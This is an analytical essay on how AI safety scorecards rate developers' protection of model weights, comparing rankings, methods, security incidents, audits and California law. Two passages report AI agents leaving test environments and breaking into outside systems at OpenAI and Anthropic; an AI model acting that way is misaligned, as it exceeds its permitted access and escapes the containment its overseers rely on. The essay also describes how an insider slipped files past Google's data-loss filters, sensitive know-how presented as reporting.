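Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. Their scores fell slightly in July 2026. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.31 to 2.28, and Google DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01. Of the three, only OpenAI changed grade, dropping from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3.

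The index's other main finding was that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth while xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Their places in December 2025 reflected only small differences in score. The developers in fourth to eighth place all scored between 0.98 and 1.17, and xAI led Meta by only 0.07 points. By July, Meta led xAI by a substantial 0.67 points, with 1.32 to xAI's 0.65. DeepSeek's score fell slightly more than xAI's, from 1.02 to 0.47, but it dropped only one place.

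The institute's questionnaire may partly explain why Meta and xAI swapped places. Future of Life Institute records show that xAI answered it for the December edition and Meta did not. In July, Meta answered and xAI did not. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* names xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral as the four that didn't respond. Answering the questionnaire is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and the answers give the panel evidence that a developer may not have published, on subjects such as whistleblowing. Meta's grade for information sharing rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. xAI's grade for governance also fell, from D to F.

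The questionnaire can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek didn't answer it either time and still lost more than half a point. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions, complaints that a completed questionnaire might not have settled. Meta got credit for a framework with more detail on how its models could cause harm. None of the reasons the Future of Life Institute lists for either company concerns the protection of model weights, so these changes in rank are not evidence that Meta's weights became safer or xAI's less safe.

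Mistral finished last in its first appearance. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for weight security, but Mistral's promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework applied whether or not its models were open.

### Overall rank and security rank

SaferAI's study includes every subscore for all twelve developers, so their security scores can be compared directly with their overall results. Amazon scores highest on containment measures, the security controls that prevent theft or escape, with 74%. Microsoft is second with 49%, and both companies are in the middle of the overall ranking. OpenAI is second overall but ties with Naver for last place on containment thresholds, the security levels that a framework requires once a model has a given capability. Google DeepMind ranks first on those thresholds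 but fifth overall.

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly, about 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the scores from the study's appendix, overall rank has a correlation of about 0.57 with rank on containment measures and about 0.49 with rank on containment thresholds. The correlation between the two security subscores is only about 0.22.

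Developers with higher overall scores tend to have higher security scores, but there are many exceptions. The twelve developers make 66 possible pairs. In 42 of them, the developer with the higher overall score also scores higher for containment thresholds, meaning that it has set clearer security requirements. In 17, it scores lower, and the remaining seven are ties.

These correlations cover too few developers to support general conclusions, and a single developer can change them substantially. OpenAI accounts for nine of the 17 reversed pairs because its framework does not state what level of containment would be enough. Without OpenAI, the correlation between overall rank and containment thresholds rises from 0.49 to about 0.82.

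The low correlation between the two security subscores is more informative. Amazon describes its encryption and other controls over nearly three pages, but says much less about what those controls must achieve, and scores 25% for thresholds. A developer can describe its controls without saying which attackers they should stop, or do the reverse, so which developer ranks first on security depends on the subscore used.

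Security also has little effect on the overall result. Under the weights in the appendix, containment measures make up about 4.4% of a developer's total score and containment thresholds about 1.7%. Amazon's 74% for containment measures, the highest any developer received, adds just over three points to its total of 18%. If xAI, which got 0% for containment measures, had matched Amazon's description, it would have gained the same three points and still been well behind OpenAI.

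AI Lab Watch gave security twice that weight, but its security scores were near zero, so they contributed even less to the overall scores. The Future of Life Institute's index has no separate grade for the security of model weights, so its overall ranking cannot be compared with a security ranking. Amazon, which has SaferAI's best score for containment measures, is missing from both of the other main scorecards.

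On 16 of the study's 65 criteria, the highest score went to a developer outside the five that SaferAI considers the leaders in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. The second explanation seems less likely for Amazon's containment measures, since Amazon is a large cloud company that has protected customers' data for years. It is harder to dismiss for G42's thresholds, which apply mainly when a model becomes very capable.

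### Why the scorecards disagree

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in all three main scorecards, and their rankings are quite similar across them. Anthropic is always first. OpenAI ranks above Google DeepMind in every scorecard except AI Lab Watch. Meta and xAI take the last two places in AI Lab Watch and in both recent editions of the index. In SaferAI's ratings, Meta is third, just ahead of Google DeepMind, and xAI is last.

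Meta's position is the clearest example of scorecards disagreeing because they use different evidence. SaferAI puts it one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put it 16 points below. Stelling and colleagues read only safety frameworks. Meta's framework commits it more explicitly to working out how its models could cause disasters and to monitoring them after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which earn less credit from SaferAI than firm commitments.

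At AI Lab Watch, by contrast, risk assessment and support for safety research accounted for more than 11 of the 16 points between Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind scored 29% on risk assessment and 56% on support for safety research, while Meta scored 1% and 28%. SaferAI's study gives a developer no credit for publishing useful safety research unless the developer's framework turns that work into a commitment. Neither ranking is wrong about what it measures, and the two conflict only if a reader takes both as measures of which company is safer.

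The Future of Life Institute's panel uses both kinds of evidence, and its grades fit this explanation. In July 2026, Google DeepMind got a C+ for risk assessment and Meta got a D+. Their grades for safety frameworks were closer, at C and C-.

The scorecards' standards differ as much as the documents do. Microsoft had SaferAI's second-best score for containment measures but scored 0% for security at Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch. SaferAI rated how precisely the company described its controls, while Stein-Perlman rated whether it was preparing to stop attacks by the most capable states. A detailed account of ordinary corporate security therefore scores well under SaferAI's standard but gets no credit under Stein-Perlman's.

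Weighting adds to the disagreement, and outsiders can't always trace how. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch publish fixed weights for their criteria. The Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide how much each indicator within a subject counts, and keeps individual grades confidential. Two reviewers could therefore give Google DeepMind the same grade for its framework even if only one of them considered security.

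The choice of companies also affects the results, mainly the ranks. SaferAI's study excludes developers without a published framework, so it omits Mistral, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The index includes all four but leaves out most of the companies in the lower half of SaferAI's table. The gap between xAI's fourth place in the December 2025 index and its joint eighth place in SaferAI's study is therefore smaller than it looks.

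### Changes in the scoring

Some changes in rank over time came from changes in the grading. SaferAI's first ratings used everything developers had published, including research papers and the documents that accompany new models. TIME reported that SaferAI's researchers graded developers' red-teaming. By July 2025, SaferAI had narrowed its evidence to safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a research paper may describe an experiment the company never repeated, and that counting papers would give an unfair advantage to developers who publish more.

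SaferAI had a sensible reason for changing what it counts, but the change means its 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind for second place. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies. Research that could have raised Google DeepMind's score in 2024 no longer counted in 2025, so its score could have fallen even if the company had changed nothing.

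The Future of Life Institute has changed its method less drastically but more often. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then to 35 and 37, while the number of companies grew from six to nine. The last two editions are the easiest to compare because the institute kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added only two, on safety incidents and military use, neither of which concerns safety frameworks. But two of the eight reviewers left and a new one joined, and because individual grades are secret, outsiders can't tell what difference that made.

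Alibaba's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D- between the two editions, although the company still had no published framework. The institute says that Alibaba's rating and DeepSeek's, which stayed at F, largely reflect Chinese regulation. A small change in such a grade could come from the company, its government or the graders.

As a rough guide, one-point differences in SaferAI's scores can be ignored. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point between its July 2025 ratings and the twelve-developer study, although neither had revised its framework in that time. For several developers, the totals in the study's appendix are also up to a point higher than those in its main results. Meta and Google DeepMind are therefore better described as level, despite Meta's one-point lead.

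### Did the scores register changes to security promises?

Developers also revised their frameworks between 2024 and 2026, sometimes in ways that affected security. The scorecards recorded many of these revisions, but seldom in a security subscore.

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August. Stelling and colleagues found that the final version dropped a commitment to let outside experts test xAI's safeguards, and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It also left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. On tests of hacking ability, Grok 4, released between the two versions, had exceeded the draft's thresholds.

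SaferAI lowered xAI's marks for outside testing, audits, emergency procedures and sharing information. xAI's total fell from 18% to 16%, only slightly more than the drift in the scores of developers that had changed nothing. Its mark for containment measures stayed at 0% because the final framework says only that xAI has "implemented appropriate information security standards". The Future of Life Institute initially viewed the same framework more favorably, listing its publication as progress by xAI in December 2025.

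Google DeepMind's revision had a less obvious effect on security. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, still referred to RAND's security levels, which is why the company leads on containment thresholds. But it described the capabilities that trigger those levels more vaguely. Version 2.0 had given an example of a dangerous acceleration, which was AI progress at double the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates.

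A precise security level is less useful if nobody can tell when a model has reached the trigger for it. SaferAI counted Google DeepMind's vaguer triggers under capability thresholds and risk tolerance, so its containment subscore does not reflect them. The company's rounded total was 20% both before and after the revision.

The Future of Life Institute lowered Google DeepMind's grade for safety frameworks from C+ to C in July 2026. Version 3.0 of the company's framework can't be the only cause. It came out seven weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence for the December edition, which still gave the company a C+. The July edition praised the framework's wider coverage but criticised the company for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. It did not give weight security as a reason for the lower grade.

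Two revisions of Anthropic's policy matter here. In May 2025, version 2.2 added the exception for many insiders to its security standard. Stelling and colleagues graded that version but published no comparison with the previous one, and the drop in Anthropic's score since October 2024 coincides with SaferAI's change of method. The exception had no visible effect on Anthropic's security score at AI Lab Watch, where Stein-Perlman gave it 3% in July and still 3% when maintenance of the site ended in September. Other scores did change over those months, such as OpenAI's for preventing misuse, which rose from 5% to 9%.

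This was arguably the most important change to any developer's security promise in the period, because the standard no longer covered a whole group of potential thieves. A score based on how precisely a framework describes its controls can easily fail to reflect the change, since an exception can be clearly worded.

The larger revision came in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and has an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors. The AI Safety Levels, which used to define the protection a model required, are now discussed in notes in another appendix. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues contrast this revision with those at xAI and Google DeepMind because Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length.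 The scores they assigned predate version 3.0.

The Future of Life Institute did assess Anthropic's retreat on pausing, and in its July 2026 edition it asked the company to reverse it and restore the credibility of its commitments. Even so, Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-, the highest of any developer. The panel credited Anthropic for a comparatively detailed framework and for commitments to outside audits, which may well have outweighed the lost promise. But anyone who followed only the grades would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger in the months after it withdrew the one meant to enforce the rest.

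## Does a higher score mean better protection?

A score can rise while the commitment behind it weakens, and even a strong commitment does not guarantee protection. A high security score is decent evidence that a developer has described its defences at length or made a clear promise about them. It is evidence that theft would be harder only if the developer does what its documents describe, the measures in them are good enough to stop a real attacker, and the raters can tell a good measure from a long description.

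SaferAI's study of twelve frameworks is the best one for testing whether a higher score means better protection, because its security subscores are the most detailed and SaferAI is open about what they leave out.

### Do documents match practice?

Stelling and colleagues say that a score based only on frameworks could be too low if a developer protects itself better than it discloses, or too high if the developer breaks its promises. Their example of a broken promise is xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. In its framework, xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. The framework was still a draft, so xAI could argue that the commitment wasn't yet in force, but that is a weak defence.

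Outsiders could tell that xAI had broken this promise partly because it didn't concern weight security. Anyone can see that a model card is missing. But if a developer promised to require two employees' approval for any copying of its weights, and then let one employee do it alone, nobody outside the company would know. A lack of known violations is therefore much weaker evidence that a developer has kept its promises about security than that it has kept its promises about publication.

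When raters have evidence of how a company behaves, it sometimes contradicts the company's documents. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute also found that the public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and stance on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute cannot assess weight security. It has no evidence of conduct in that area to check companies' documents against, and it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

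SaferAI defends its approach by arguing that its criteria cover things developers ought to document anyway. On this view, a low score means that a developer's framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That seems right about the framework, but the score is weak evidence of the company's actual security, since a company with good security can publish a poor description of it.

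### Four imaginary developers

A hypothetical example shows how inaccurate a score based on documents can be. Suppose criminals have a 5% chance each year of stealing a developer's weights if its security practices are strong, and a 40% chance if they are weak. Suppose also that raters give detailed documents a score of 75% and sparse ones 10%, both of which are steps on SaferAI's scale.

| | Detailed documents (score: 75%) | Sparse documents (score: 10%) |
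|---|---|---|
| **Strong practice (5% risk)** | Developer A: score fits | Developer B: underrated |
| **Weak practice (40% risk)** | Developer C: overrated | Developer D: score fits |

Developer C scores 65 points higher than Developer B, although C's weights are eight times as likely as B's to be stolen in a given year. A and C have the same score, as do B and D, so the score doesn't distinguish the careful developer from the careless one in either column.

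How useful a high score is as evidence of strong security practice depends on which developers write the detailed documents that earn one. Suppose ten developers have strong practice and ten have weak practice. If eight of the strong developers and two of the weak ones write detailed documents, then eight of the ten high scorers have strong practice, and a high score is useful evidence. If five of each do, a high score is no evidence either way. If three of the strong developers and seven of the weak ones do, the high scorers are on average worse protected than the low scorers.

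So the scores track protection only if developers with strong security are also more likely to write about it. There is some reason to think they are, since a company without a competent security team would struggle to produce a detailed and coherent account of its controls, and one that has worked out its controls carefully already has most of the text. But a well-defended developer may keep quiet to avoid helping attackers, or because, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, detailed commitments can create legal liability. A badly defended one may publish strong commitments mainly to help its reputation. A higher score probably does indicate better protection when comparing a serious company with a negligent one. This is much less clear among the leading developers, which can all afford good security staff and good writers.

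Nobody can fill in the boxes for the real developers, because that would require knowing what they do in practice. Google is the obvious candidate for Developer B because of its reputation, but one of the cases below makes that less clear.

### Would the promised measures work?

A developer could keep every promise in its framework and still have its model weights stolen. SaferAI scores a framework on whether it describes a process, not on whether the process is well designed. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a developer that scores well for defining its capability thresholds clearly but sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Another developer might commit to outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence.

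G42's framework shows the same problem in security. Its qualitative containment thresholds, meaning those stated in words rather than numbers, got 90%, the best mark of the twelve, for wording such as a requirement that theft be "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored organisations. Taken literally, that includes the strongest states, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet keep them out. Google DeepMind, which refers to RAND's levels and gives reasons for each, got 75%. G42's mark follows from the criterion because its promise is clear and demanding, but the criterion doesn't cover whether G42 could keep that promise.

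SaferAI has a separate criterion for proof that containment measures reach the required level. Amazon scored highest, at 50%, because it uses formal methods (mathematical proofs that a system behaves as specified) to verify some of its measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got 25% for testing theirs, and the other eight developers got 10% or less. None of the twelve proved that its measures were sufficient. A low score means that a developer has given outsiders little reason to believe its measures would work, although they still might. Readers who want to know about protection should probably look at this criterion before the ones with higher scores.

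### Detail and quality

SaferAI's scores depend largely on how much detail a framework gives. A criterion that a framework "barely" acknowledges gets 10%, one with "limited information" gets 25%, and one with "decent information" gets 50%. The definitions of 75% and 90% call for "substantial" and "comprehensive" detail. They also refer to how thorough and mature the implementation appears, but a rater who reads only the framework has to infer that from the same written detail.

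Amazon's 74% for containment measures is the hardest score to interpret. The company's nearly three pages on these measures name an encryption method, AES-256 GCM, and a key management service certified at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, an American government standard for encryption modules. These details are useful because they are specific enough to be proved false, and the certification means somebody outside the company has tested the module. But encryption mainly protects stored weights from people who don't have the key. Software has to decrypt the weights before a model can run, so an insider with legitimate access, or a hacker who takes over that insider's account, may not need to break the encryption. A developer could score higher for three pages on encryption than for one sentence limiting access to a dozen people, even if the access limit were the bigger obstacle to a thief.

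A framework can also be detailed about the wrong security measures. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40% for containment measures. Anthropic's framework set out the security measures for its AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) under six headings, from offices to supply chain, but gave only general outcomes for the stricter ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had already moved its strongest model to ASL-3 in May 2025, so much of the detail that earned the mark concerned protection for its weaker models.

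Raters also disagree about where one score ends and the next begins. The middle steps of SaferAI's scale are 25 points apart, and Stelling and colleagues accept that the boundary between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is not always sharp. Several researchers reviewed every score and revised them until few disagreements remained, which makes the scores consistent. The study also publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each score, more than 100,000 words in all, so readers can challenge them. But agreement doesn't make the scores valid, because raters may agree only because they are all impressed by long descriptions.

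### Security failures at rated developers

If the scores did track protection, one would expect more security failures at developers with low scores. Three well-documented cases allow a rough comparison.

The DeepSeek case fits the scores best. In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's systems from the outside and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password (Fortune, 2025). It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and anyone who opened it had full control over it. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to extract passwords and files from the server, depending on its configuration, but Wiz did not try this. DeepSeek closed the database promptly after Wiz reported it.

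Six months later, the Future of Life Institute gave DeepSeek an F when the company first appeared in its index, and AI Lab Watch gave it 0% for security. Both results agree with what Wiz found, but neither predicted it. Before the discovery, a scorecard could have recorded that DeepSeek had published no safety framework. That suggests inattention, whereas a simple scan would have found the open database. The failure also exposed users and internal systems more than model weights, which DeepSeek publishes anyway.

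Google's case is harder to reconcile with the scores. Linwei Ding, a software engineer there, began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his indictment in March 2024 in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. Prosecutors alleged that Ding got past Google's data loss prevention systems by pasting material into the notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those. They also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in December 2023 so that he appeared to be at work while he was in China.

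The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding took more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. That August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft counts stand, although MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

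No scorecard could have warned of Ding's uploads, because none existed at the time. Among today's scorecards, the White House study gave Google no point for an insider threat programme because it found nothing public about one. That may have been unfair to Google, which did have a system meant to catch people like Ding, but the system didn't catch these uploads. The 75% that SaferAI gave Google DeepMind for qualitative containment thresholds would not have helped, because a threshold written in a framework doesn't show that a PDF can slip past a filter. Google DeepMind's own claim in 2025 of only SL2 was more informative, because RAND's threat model doesn't include insiders below SL3. A careful reader would not have taken that claim as a promise to stop an employee like Ding.

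The most recent case is still an allegation. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 with hiding a recorder in a conference room. According to the complaint, security footage showed the engineer near the room half a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

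OpenAI ranked second in the July 2026 index and second overall in SaferAI's study. A grader could have learned from its framework what controls it planned for models of High capability, but not that one of its conference rooms lacked a camera. Whether the case counts against OpenAI is also debatable. OpenAI says it found the recorder a few days after the engineer planted it, identified him and called the FBI. A company with worse security might never have found the recorder, and so would have had no incident to report.

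None of the three cases involved a known theft of weights. The best comparison for that is the two leaks that RAND counted, of a Meta model and a Mistral model. Both companies got an F the first time the index graded them, but this is weak evidence for the scores because the grades came after the leaks and didn't measure weight security.

### Why the cases cannot settle the matter

The record appears mixed, with failures near both the top and the bottom of the index. But even if only low-scoring companies had failed, that would prove little, because the index graded just nine companies in July 2026. If three of those nine had lost their weights, all three would be in the bottom five about 12% of the time by chance alone.

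The known cases are also a poor sample of all cases. Ding copied files for about a year and still had them in December 2023, when he downloaded them to his own computer. A more careful thief might have left no trace. Companies can also overlook intrusions by their own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left test environments and broken into outside systems, which prompted Anthropic to check its records and find three similar incidents (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*).

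Comparisons of security incidents also depend on which incidents become public. DeepSeek's open database became known because a security company went looking and published what it found. The Ding case became public through an indictment, and the OpenAI case through a complaint that didn't name the company. OpenAI then confirmed the story. A theft would not appear in any comparison if it happened in a country where prosecutors keep such cases quiet, or at a company that dismissed the thief and said nothing.

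Attackers don't spread their efforts evenly either, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose one developer has the best model and faces 100 serious attempts at theft, of which 2% succeed. Another has a mediocre model and faces ten attempts, of which 20% succeed. Both lose their weights twice. If half of the thefts at the first developer become public but only a tenth of those at the second, the expected number of publicly known thefts is 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The first developer would then appear five times worse, even though each attempt against it is only a tenth as likely to succeed.

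The figures are invented, but the direction of the bias is realistic. Developers with the best models tend to score well, but they are also the most attractive targets for theft and get more attention from journalists and prosecutors. The incidents at Google and OpenAI are therefore weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. For the same reason, a low-scoring developer's lack of known incidents doesn't show that its score is unfair.

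### What the scores are good for

The scores are much more reliable as measures of commitment than of protection. xAI's 0% for containment measures is accurate however good its unpublished security may be, and it matters because a developer that has made no specific promises can cut its security budget next year without breaking any. OpenAI's 10% for qualitative containment thresholds is informative for a similar reason, because without a stated threshold nobody can say that the company has fallen short.

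Publishing a security standard also lets outsiders see when a company weakens it. Stein-Perlman could criticise Anthropic's exception for insiders only because Anthropic had published both the old wording and the new. If the company had never written down a standard, it could have made the same exception in private.

California fines developers that violate their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may bring developers' practices closer to their frameworks over time. On its own, such a law encourages developers to write vague commitments, but SaferAI's preference for firm commitments encourages firm ones. This is perhaps the best argument for grading documents, and it holds even if the scores don't track protection today.

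Comparing developers also weakens the excuse that a commitment is impractical. A developer that took the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each of SaferAI's criteria would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Some of those provisions may not suit every company. But Amazon has published nearly three pages on its containment measures, so Naver should explain why it has published none. The study also gives each developer specific suggestions for improvement on every criterion.

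### Have ratings changed anyone's security?

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. That makes it plausible that ratings improve security, but no developer seems to have publicly given a rating as its reason for changing its security policy.

The timing of the known revisions isn't encouraging. SaferAI published ratings in July 2025, and by the end of September xAI and Google DeepMind had both weakened their frameworks. They might have weakened their frameworks further without the ratings, but nobody can check that. Several developers have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute notes that they did so as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Legal deadlines give developers a stronger motive than poor ratings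 do.

Incidents have prompted change more clearly than scores have. OpenAI put a camera in its conference room after it found a recorder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company made in the month after it reported its test incidents. Anthropic attributed those incidents partly to "a failure of operational security". The company had come first in every edition of the index by then, so a bad grade is unlikely to have prompted the changes.

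G42 is the closest the raters have come to a success. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and G42 then got the highest mark for qualitative containment thresholds. This shows that a developer will adopt a rater's ideas when it asks for them. However, SaferAI influenced G42 through advice, and it is unknown whether G42's security improved along with its framework.

Ratings may also encourage developers to improve their documents rather than their security. Writing three good pages about security costs far less than rebuilding a data centre, and it can earn the same marks on a scorecard based only on documents. If Developer B responds to its low score by describing the strong defences it already has, the scorecard becomes more accurate. If Developer D responds by describing defences it doesn't have, its accurate low score is replaced by a misleadingly high one, like Developer C's.

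## What evidence could a security rating rest on?

Better ratings need evidence that a developer can't produce simply by writing well. Developers have a reason to withhold it, since some details of their defences would clearly help attackers. A network diagram, a list of employees who can access the model weights, or a description of an unfixed flaw could save a thief weeks of work.

Cryptographers design ciphers to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything except the key. Company networks rarely meet that standard because they combine many products and depend on people who make mistakes, so secrecy gives them some protection. But developers also withhold facts that would help a thief very little.

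| A developer could publish | It has good reason to withhold |
|---|---|
| The kind of attacker it aims to stop | The routes it expects that attacker to try |
| Who audited its security, when, and what the audit left out | The auditor's test records |
| The verdict, and how many serious problems remain | How to exploit those problems |
| That an intrusion happened, and what the intruder reached | Technical details while the investigation continues |

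Some developers have already published information about their security without revealing how to get past it. For example, Google DeepMind said it had reached SL2, the second-lowest of RAND's security levels. Outsiders could infer from this roughly which attackers the company expected to stop.

Unfavourable verdicts are the hardest to publish, because criminals can learn from them which developers are worth attacking. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish, and auditors could do the same. That delay would be too short for a problem that takes two years of construction to fix. In that case, the developer's interest in silence conflicts with the public's interest in knowing.

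### Certificates, break-in tests and scans

Large developers already publicise the security certificates that business customers ask for, which are one kind of outside evidence. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. For ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, auditors check that a company identifies its risks, chooses controls to match and keeps reviewing them.

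Anthropic and OpenAI advertise both to their customers, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have both for their cloud services. The full SOC 2 report normally goes only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

These certificates are evidence that somebody outside the company has examined its controls, which a safety framework doesn't provide. But the company decides which systems are examined, so a certificate for a business chatbot may not cover the research computers on which staff train the next model. Neither standard specifies what kind of attacker the company must be able to stop, so a certificate can't be converted into a RAND level. Certificates may help raters identify a careless developer, but not rank five companies that are all certified.

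According to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, the AICPA and the company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination combined with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent retesting is an improvement, but testing an agent's behavior does not show how hard its weights would be to steal.

A penetration test, in which a company hires people to break into its systems, is more direct evidence of whether someone could steal the model weights. Testers who reach the weights prove that a route exists, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that there is none. Testers may have only two weeks and a fixed fee, while a state could spend two years on an attack. The rules also often forbid methods a real thief might use, such as bribing an employee. Even repeated tests can miss a lot. If each team has a one-in-four chance of finding a particular hole, three independent teams will all miss it about 42%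 of the time.

Developers generally share the results of these tests with customers in confidence, if at all. A grader who learns only that a test took place should give little credit for it. The useful facts are whether the model weights were a target, how long the testers had, what they were forbidden to do, and whether they got in.

Scans of internet-facing systems need no cooperation from the developer, so a scorecard could use them on every company, including those that ignore questionnaires. None of the three main scorecards does. Wiz found DeepSeek's open database this way, and scans can also reveal outdated software and passwords that employees have posted by accident. Such faults are a sign of carelessness. Scans can't reveal much about model weights, which should not be reachable from the public internet, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the weights are safe. Graders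 would also have to adjust for size, since a company like Google has far more systems to scan than a start-up and will probably have more visible faults.

### Audits with a public verdict

The most promising evidence is an audit in which outsiders see everything and publish only their conclusions. Financial audits have long worked this way, with investors reading the auditor's opinion while the working papers stay private. For the security of model weights, the published part could be a page long and state the auditor, the dates, the systems covered, the kind of attacker considered and the verdict.

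No major developer seems to have published such a verdict on its weights against a named security level. OpenAI's framework promised public summaries of security audits, but Stein-Perlman doubted that OpenAI would keep this promise. METR found that all twelve frameworks it compared provide for some internal or external oversight, but an intention to have oversight falls well short of an audit. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. It asked Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up ways of auditing its framework.

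It matters a great deal who controls what evaluators publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. Remedies under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator placed at one developer from working at another at the same time.

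Those talks were about evaluations of models and their risks, but the same difficulty would arise with security. A developer can fairly ask to remove a description of its network from a report, but not the finding that the network failed. Reuters also quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that information relevant to risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Agreeing before the audit on which items the auditor will always publish would settle most of those arguments.

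The choice of auditor also matters. Suppose a badly defended developer has a one-in-five chance of passing any single audit. If it commissions three and publishes only the best result, its chance of having at least one pass to publish rises to about 49%. Desai warns of two less deliberate versions of this problem. Assessors may review controls that their own firm helped design, and customers may mistake a very narrow report for a general endorsement. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the warnings are still sensible. A scorecard could act on them by giving credit for an audit only if the developer discloses the audit's scope and any commercial ties with the auditor.

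Auditors would also need a standard to audit against. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This is probably less of a problem for weight security than for judging a model's behaviour, because people have long experience of protecting valuable files. But SL5 is the only level with a detailed standard of its own. An auditor assessing a developer against SL3 would have to decide what meets that level, and ought to publish that decision with the verdict.

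### Incident reports

Incident reports are the only kind of evidence here that comes from defences failing in practice. Recent examples are OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, in the summer of 2026, of break-ins by AI agents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count has since risen to four and that Meta has disclosed a similar testing incident.

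These reports are relevant to information security, since a test environment that a model can leave isn't fully isolated. But none of them describes stolen weights, and a grader couldn't infer from them how well the same company guards its weights, which may be stored on different machines under different controls.

It would be fairer for a rating to reward prompt disclosure and a clear account of the cause, and to deduct marks when the same failure happens again or someone else reveals it, than to deduct marks simply for reporting an incident. Penalising reports would favour developers that never look for incidents. The Future of Life Institute already has an indicator for reporting serious incidents and notifying governments, but it belongs to information sharing and doesn't single out theft.

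### What the law requires

Legislators have begun to require some of this evidence. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to have a framework covering ten subjects, including how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is complying with its own framework. A specific promise about security is therefore somewhat better evidence now than when it was purely voluntary.

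A developer may black out passages to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, but it must then keep the full text for five years. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, so graders can at least see that something is missing.

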